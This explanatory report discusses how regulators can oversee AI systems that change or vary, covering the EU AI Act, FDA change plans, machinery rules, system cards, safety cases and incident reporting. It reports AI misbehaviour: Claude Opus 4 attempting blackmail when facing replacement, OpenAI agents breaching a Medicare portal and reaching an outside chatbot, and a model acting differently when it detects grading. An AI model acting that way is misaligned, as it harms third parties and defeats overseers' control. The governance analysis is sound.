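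Article 15 requires "appropriate" accuracy but sets no minimum. An error rate that is appropriate for small loans might be far too high for a robot's brakes, and the Commission has to encourage better ways of measuring accuracy. The rule on feedback loops is more specific and is aimed at systems like the continually learning loan model that stopped lending to the self-employed. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists feedback loops as a cause of distribution shift, alongside changes such as a new X-ray machine. Controlling feedback loops therefore also helps a developer keep its test results valid.

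The developer must also prepare technical documentation for the authorities. Under Annex IV of the Act, this documentation must identify the system's version and explain how it relates to earlier ones. It must include the test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, and test logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. Complete logs could reveal the nine versions that a summary left out.

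However, the loan model's developer will carry out the assessment itself. Article 43 requires an outside body to assess some biometric systems but not credit scoring, so an authority may never look at the test logs unless it has a reason to ask for them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reported that several member states had still not appointed their authorities.

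Older systems get a further concession. If the developer starts selling the loan model before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) It is unclear whether adjusting a model's parameters every night counts as changing its design. If it doesn't, the model could stay outside the rules for years, even if it comes to decide many cases differently from the version first sold.

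Monitoring matters most for a model like that, and Recital 155, in the Act's preamble, also links monitoring to systems that keep learning. Article 72, which contains the monitoring duty, has not been postponed. But it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, so the loan model's developer may have three months to apply it.

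### Updates that a regulator approves in advance

Under the AI Act, a change after sale is a substantial modification if it was not planned for in the first assessment and it affects the system's purpose or its compliance with the high-risk requirements. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the full definition. Changing the operating system may qualify, according to Recital 128. If each night's learning qualified, the loan model could need 365 assessments a year.

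Article 43 therefore exempts changes to a continually learning system if the developer determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The developer can't say what the new parameters will be, but it can describe how the system will learn and what results it has to maintain, such as an error rate below 6% on each month's test. Annex IV requires a "detailed description" of the planned changes and of how the developer will keep the system compliant. If the developer wrote only that the model would improve with experience, the description would hardly be detailed enough.

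The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, has developed this idea further. Since a 2022 change in the law, it can approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA recommends that the manufacturer describe the changes it plans, explain how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

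Suppose a company sells software that, like the Google system in the British study, recommends which women to recall after a mammogram. The company expects hospitals to buy new X-ray machines, so its plan allows it to retrain the software on their images. It will test each update on 500 cancers scanned with the new machine, and release it only if the 95% interval for sensitivity starts at 85% or higher. An update that finds 450 of the 500 has an interval from 87% to 92%, so the company can release it. An update that finds 440 just fails, because its interval starts at 84.9%, and hospitals keep the old version. (The plan would also need a limit on false alarms, since software that recalled every woman would find all 500 cancers.)

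The company then discovers that the same images contain signs of heart disease. It can't add a heart warning under this plan, because that would give the software a new purpose that the plan has no test for. It would have to apply to the FDA again, even if the warning worked well.

The 85% floor is better than a comparison with the previous version. If the plan allowed each update to be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could lower sensitivity by ten points.

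### Robots with learned safety functions

The EU's Machinery Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety. The Regulation covers robots and has special rules for safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".

In the kitchen robot, stopping the arm when a child comes near is a safety function, while gripping a cup is not. Manufacturers can certify many machines themselves, but if a self-evolving program decides when the arm stops, they must have an outside body assess that function.

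The Regulation also limits what a self-evolving control system may do. It must not make the robot act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the robot at all times. The manufacturer must ensure that the safety software records data about its decisions, and those records must remain available for a year. The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover foreseeable hazards from how the robot is intended to develop. An inspector can check several of these requirements without predicting the robot's next movement, for example by trying to make the robot leave its permitted space.

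These rules give manufacturers a reason to keep self-learning systems out of safety functions. The robot's maker could use a fixed program that stops the arm whenever anything comes within 50 centimetres. The arm would stop more often than necessary, but the maker would avoid the special rules for self-evolving safety functions.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". On a narrow reading, the phrase excludes a child detector that stopped learning before delivery. Such a detector could still miss a child in a costume unlike anything in its training data.

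For machinery, the July 2026 amendment requires the Commission to add the AI Act's high-risk requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP notes that their effect will depend on how the Commission words them.

### System cards

A general-purpose model has no single task that a regulator could test it on. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, usually publish a system card with each major release. The card describes the tests they ran, the results and the safeguards they added.

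A developer can state uncertainty usefully in a card by reporting both what it doesn't know and what it has done about it. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had ruled this out for its earlier models. Anthropic did not claim that Opus 4 had crossed the danger threshold, but it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

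Other results in a card are easy to misread. The same card describes an invented scenario in which Opus 4 learned that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In one version, the model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the figure shows what it could do under pressure, not how often users would encounter such behaviour. A regulator would need to know the scenario to interpret the percentage.

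### Safety cases

A system card may contain hundreds of results without explaining how they show that the risk is acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases, which are meant to provide that explanation. A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. Britain introduced them for offshore oil platforms after the 1988 Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people.

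*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. That wording matters because an agent can do harm during training or testing, before anybody has bought it. A simplified safety case for training an agent might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | During training, the agent will not connect to any computer outside the company. |
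| Argument | The network blocks outside connections. If the block fails, an alarm alerts staff, who stop the run. |
| Evidence | Testers tried 3,000 times to get a connection out and never succeeded. They also staged 200 breaches, and the alarm detected all of them. |
| What would defeat the claim | The agent finds a route the testers did not try, or staff fail to act on the alarm. |

By the rule of three, 3,000 failed attempts mean that up to 0.1% of similar attempts might succeed. By the same rule, the 200 alarms mean that the miss rate could be as high as 1.5%. Neither figure covers attempts by a new route or how long staff take to respond.

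Both weaknesses have already appeared in practice. When an OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot in September 2026, the alarm worked, but the run continued for more than two hours. A developer who had asked in advance what could undermine the claim might have made the alarm stop the run automatically.

The main weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes it and usually wants to release the system. A British military aircraft, a Nimrod, had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. A regulator can reduce this risk by asking somebody independent, with access to the same evidence, to write the argument against release.

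### How soon should a developer report an incident?

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the breach from documents the Australian government released in November.

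| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tip-offs at Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security team sees the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |

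The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity bodies did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email, so OpenAI did not cause all of the delay. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

OpenAI knew about a breach for at least 29 days before reporting it. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. An early report may be wrong and cause needless alarm, but a website's owner can't look for damage or close the gap until they hear about the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach might never have come to light without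 OpenAI's email, and that he said the company had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

An early notice could separate what the developer knows from what it is still checking. In August, OpenAI could have written something like this:

> One of our AI agents got into your Medicare statistics portal without permission in June. We are still working out which files it read. So far we have found no sign that it reached patient records. The weakness it used may still be there, and we can show your security team how it works. We will send an update within three days, even if we have learned nothing new.

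The company's later conduct shows that it could have given notice sooner. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, the company now monitors models in real time during tests and told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

Legal deadlines for reporting incidents vary. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, according to the law firm CMS. If counted from 12 August, that deadline would have fallen on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours.

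The Medicare breach might have fallen outside such rules even if it had happened in Europe. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights, and reading health statistics probably doesn't qualify. The Act also excludes most research and testing before a product goes on sale, though not testing in real-world conditions. California's definition is also narrow, mostly covering deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so regulators who want to hear about near misses have to ask for them explicitly.

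A deadline that starts when the developer learns of an incident also doesn't limit how long the developer takes to find it. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, longer than it took to report it. If the law penalised late reports but didn't require monitoring, a developer could comply by not looking for incidents. OpenAI did look, and has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day on the review, which a company with less money or less public pressure might not spend.

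Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome this. OpenAI had already published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but notice in Australia still came late.

### Can a regulator test something that varies?

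A safety certificate for a kettle is useful because the kettles sold are almost identical to the one tested. Critics can fairly object that this reasoning fails for a chatbot that answers the same question in different ways, or a loan model that has changed since its assessment, because an inspector who watches one successful run learns very little about the next.

But inspectors have long dealt with variation by testing samples. Suppose a regulator runs a customer-service agent on 1,000 randomly chosen tasks and approves it if it makes no more than four serious errors. If the true error rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of approval is

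$$P(\text{approve}) = \sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{1000}{k} p^k (1-p)^{1000-k}$$

An agent with a true rate of 0.2% passes about 95% of the time, while one with a rate of 1% passes about 3% of the time. Between those rates, the result depends heavily on chance, and an agent with a rate of 0.5% passes 44% of the time. The regulator can usually tell a 0.2% agent from a 1% agent without predicting any individual answer. It can run more tests to narrow the uncertain range, or repeat the test after an update.

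A regulator can also test limits, such as the robot's permitted space, and inspect processes, such as whether the company retests after each update. Inspecting a process is less useful if the regulator only confirms that documents exist. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* offers yes-or-no checks for the AI Act, including whether the developer has documented its error rates and completed robustness tests. A developer could answer yes to both with a system that fails half the time. The regulator has to read the results and decide whether they are good enough, which is difficult while the standards are still missing.

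Sampling works less well for agents that can do rare but serious damage, because showing that such damage is rare enough can take millions of runs. An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The Claude model that Anthropic trained on badly graded tasks did this when its prompts mentioned grading. More runs of the same test would not solve that problem, so the regulator would also need records of what the agent does in ordinary use and limits that hold even if the agent misbehaves.
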